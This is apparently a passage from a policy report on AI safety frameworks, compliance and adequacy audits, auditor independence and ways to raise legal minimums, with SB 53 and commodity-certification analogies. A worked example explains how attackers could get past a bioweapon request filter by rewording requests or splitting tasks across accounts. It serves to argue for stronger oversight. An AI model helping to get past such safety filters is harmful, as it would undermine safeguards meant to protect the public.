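A sawmill cannot rewrite the forest law that its auditor applies, whereas California's legislators started from AI developers' own frameworks when they wrote SB 53. In the bill's findings, they credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all developers reported enough. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and compliance cases, reproduces these findings.

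This history supports the idea of a ratchet, because a voluntary practice became a legal duty within about two years. Wildeford compares it with aviation, where the airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of federal rules. But California copied only the form of the frameworks, not their content, so a developer that weakens its own framework also weakens what the state can enforce.

In 2022, Auld, Casovan and colleagues drew on the history of private standards, including those for sustainability, to describe three reasons companies and campaigners use them: to fend off state regulation, to push the state towards particular rules, or to inspire it by showing what is possible. They thought that AI ethics standards mostly served the second purpose, and that the first ones to win acceptance might keep an advantage over later rivals. California's adoption of the developers' format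 fits this account and is a reason to worry about starting with a modest standard. But the three categories describe motives, so they do not predict whether a standard that survives will also become stricter.

Auld and colleagues expected growing demands for regulation, prominent failures and local needs to upset this pattern. Two of the four researchers worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which was developing its own certification programme. The Institute said that costly state demands could lead companies to focus on resisting regulation. OpenAI, by contrast, responded to the Hugging Face attack by asking California for a stricter law.

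### Months instead of decades

Commodity standards can take decades to rise, as the American rule on outdoor space for organic hens shows. AI regulators may not have that long. Wildeford notes that AI systems often go from random guessing at a task to outperforming people within two or three years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may mislead readers even sooner, within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools.

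Legal minimums in other industries have often risen only after people died. In 1937 a medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the government then made drug approval mandatory. The collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. Nobody can rely on disasters to bring about better rules if the first one might kill millions. Smaller incidents can also prompt reform, as the Hugging Face attack shows, so learning is still possible when the technology changes fast. But starting with a modest rule and waiting for a coalition to demand a better one is a much better plan for forestry than for AI.

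### Worst, average or best practice

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, and OpenAI highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 54 per cent.

Apple's score matters little for catastrophic risk, because its models were not among the most capable. The six companies that scored highest on paper were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and several of them also build the most capable models. The situation was nearly the reverse in palm oil, where certified plantations had little forest left to protect. If leading firms lower their standards, the harm could be much greater in AI than in palm oil.

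An example with invented figures shows how the worst and best practice combine. Five developers have equally capable models. Four are careful, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The fifth is careless and has a 2 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.98) = 2.4 per cent.

| | Each careful developer | Careless developer | At least one catastrophe in a year |
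|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.1% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Floor halves the careless developer's risk | 0.1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| The careful developers also slip | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
| The careful developers slip further | 0.5% | 1% | 3.0% |

When the risks are this small, the total is close to their sum, so the careless developer accounts for most of it. A floor that improves only that company removes about 40 per cent of the total risk. But the law increases the total if the four careful developers respond by letting their own risks rise above about 0.35 per cent each. The best measure is therefore the total risk from all developers with dangerous models. An average safety score could hide that risk, because a company that scores half as well may be twenty times as dangerous.

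Best practice also matters because the leading developers are usually the first to develop a new AI capability, so for some months their safeguards may be the only ones in use. Legislators can then use those safeguards as examples of what a higher legal minimum could require.

Real risks are not independent, since a thief who steals one company's model can run it without that company's safeguards. The 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged 17 per cent on protecting models from theft, and 11 scored zero. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, because the researchers counted only what companies had published.

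### A safeguard that works as written and still fails

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) treats compliance and adequacy as separate questions, and a company can pass an audit of one and fail an audit of the other.

Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold for biological weapons. If a model can give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, the company must add a filter before releasing it. The filter must block at least 95 per cent of a fixed list of 1,000 forbidden requests. Tests show that a new model has crossed the threshold. Engineers add a filter that blocks 970 of the requests, and the company releases the model.

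The compliance auditor reads the framework, the test results and the release form, and confirms that the filter is running on the model that customers use. The company has kept every promise, so it passes. The audit was still worth doing, because it might have revealed that an employee had quietly switched the filter off for a large customer.

The adequacy auditor starts with what an attacker would do. The filter let through 3 per cent of the test requests. If each reworded request independently has the same chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The framework does not require the company to ban suspicious accounts. An attacker could also divide the work into harmless-looking questions sent from several accounts, which Brundage and colleagues say people have already done. The auditor concludes that the filter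 would barely delay a patient attacker and fails the company.

The company may ask how much harm this weakness would really cause. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm as

attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success,

and then subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year and a successful one would kill 100,000 people. Without the model, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If the model raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the toll rises to 2,000. An auditor whose limit is 100 extra deaths a year would fail the model. If the model raises the chance only to 1.2 in 10,000, there are 40 extra deaths and it passes.

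Nobody knows what the right numerical minimum is. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support one. They produced figures for cyberattacks, but many of these rest on their own assumptions. The company would therefore have grounds to contest the auditor's verdict on adequacy, but it could hardly dispute whether the filter was switched on.

The two audits would differ less if the framework made better promises. If it had required the filter to withstand two weeks of attacks by outside experts, the compliance auditor would have had to check something much closer to real safety. The experts would need to choose their own methods, because a company that knows the test in advance can build a filter just to pass it.

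### What an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against the law, industry best practice and their own promises, since keeping a trivial promise proves little. Their paper proposes four levels of assurance, with very uncertain cost estimates. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
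|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months; tests with safeguards removed, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
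| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody knows about |

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 4 infeasible at the time.

The levels measure how hard the auditor would be to fool, not how strict the standard is. A level 4 audit that covered only the developer's own framework would still pass the weak filter, with more certainty than before.

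The cost of an audit is a much smaller obstacle for a frontier AI company than for a family sawmill. A $1 million audit is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that only just meets California's $500 million threshold. Giving auditors access is harder, because an auditor who can study a model closely might also leak its secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and logging every file they open.

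### Who chooses the auditor

Aviation shows what can happen when a company checks its own work. Boeing came to certify 96 per cent of its 737 MAX's parts under powers delegated by the American regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they had felt undue pressure from management.

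Outside auditors are not fully independent if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The small number of AI developers makes this worse. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each. It might also fear losing access to a client's next model.

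A public body could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. If each of the twelve companies with a published framework needed a $1 million audit every year, the levy would have to raise $12 million annually. The experience of biofuels and palm oil supports ending the practice of companies choosing and paying their own auditors, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which alternative works best and did not recommend one.

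The strongest objection is that an assigned auditor may not understand the technology and would then be easy to mislead. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes the pool of qualified reviewers as small and partly overlapping with the companies under review. Homewood and colleagues add that companies usually look for reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations.

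Google has proposed an industry-backed organisation, under federal supervision, to set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. This would bring in expertise but also give the companies influence over the people who judge them. Brundage and colleagues would reserve a significant share of the seats on the board of any such organisation for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

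### Keeping the minimum up to date

Legislators could require every developer to match the best safeguards in use. SaferAI's scores suggest that most developers would have a lot to copy. A leader would lose little if rivals had to copy its safeguards, because customers do not seem to pay much for them. The drawback would be legal uncertainty, because someone would have to decide which practice was best and whether it suited a different model.

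But matching the leader is not enough where the whole industry is weak, as it may be on preventing theft. The leaders could also lower the standard by relaxing their own practices. Basing the standard on the best practice any developer has ever adopted would prevent this, but it would also preserve measures that companies had dropped for good reasons. Anterola and colleagues instead propose common minimum thresholds with a shared method of measurement. For AI systems that automate AI research, they offer a minimum based on the measured pace of progress, which they say already covers the wording used by the three main companies.

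In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) would leave the content of the rules to voluntary standards that companies, experts and others develop in an open process. They call this the most promising "second-best" approach, citing its successes with earlier digital technologies. The main difficulty is speed, because traditional standards take years to change, while AI systems change within months.

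Fixed review dates would force officials to revisit outdated rules, such as a computing threshold that more efficient training has made obsolete. But the commodity evidence gives little reason to expect reviews to raise standards. The EU's timber agreements had five-yearly reviews, and the Deforestation Regulation's 2026 review looked for ways to simplify the law. Every review also takes up officials' time and gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule.

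A review is more likely to raise the floor if officials can tighten the rule themselves but need legislators' approval to loosen it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did the opposite with its size thresholds. Reviewing after relevant events also matters more than reviewing on fixed dates. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, its safeguards after each major release or incident, and its fastest-changing systems continuously.

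### Leaving room for stricter practice

Evidence from other trades best supports letting companies exceed the legal minimum. After the American organic rule limited certifiers' own seals, stricter labels took about sixteen years to return. Letting a company hold itself to a stricter standard has almost no downside for a government. Letting states set stricter rules has a larger one, because companies then have to follow several laws. The main objection is that freedom to exceed the minimum may not be enough, since Anthropic was free to keep its promise to pause and still dropped it.

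Developers could try to solve that problem by jointly committing to a strict standard, as the soy traders did. Competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel, and a government that disliked it could withdraw tax breaks or contracts. A law that expressly allowed joint safety commitments would remove the antitrust risk. It would need narrow limits, since rivals allowed to delay a model together could use the delay to keep out a newcomer.

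Companies that promise more than the law requires also need some protection, or their lawyers will advise them to promise less. A statute could waive the penalty for breaking a stricter promise if the company had met the legal minimum, reported the failure quickly and corrected it. The developer that tested ten of its twelve models could then keep the words "every model" in its compliance framework and admit to the two it missed. There is no direct evidence that this would work. The waiver could also make promises less reliable, because a company could advertise a strict policy, break it repeatedly and confess each time. It should exclude repeated failures and anything the company tried to hide.

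Governments can also reward stricter practice, as Indonesia does for logging companies with good sustainability grades. For AI companies, legislators have considered protection from lawsuits as a reward. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think protection is most justified when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not have prevented. But any such protection leaves some victims without compensation, and companies may stop improving once they qualify for it.

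Government purchasing is a safer reward because it takes no rights away from anyone. A health ministry could buy only from developers that had passed an adequacy audit, and raise the required standard with each new contract. It might pay more or have fewer products to choose from. It would also have no influence over developers that do not sell to governments, and these could include careless ones.
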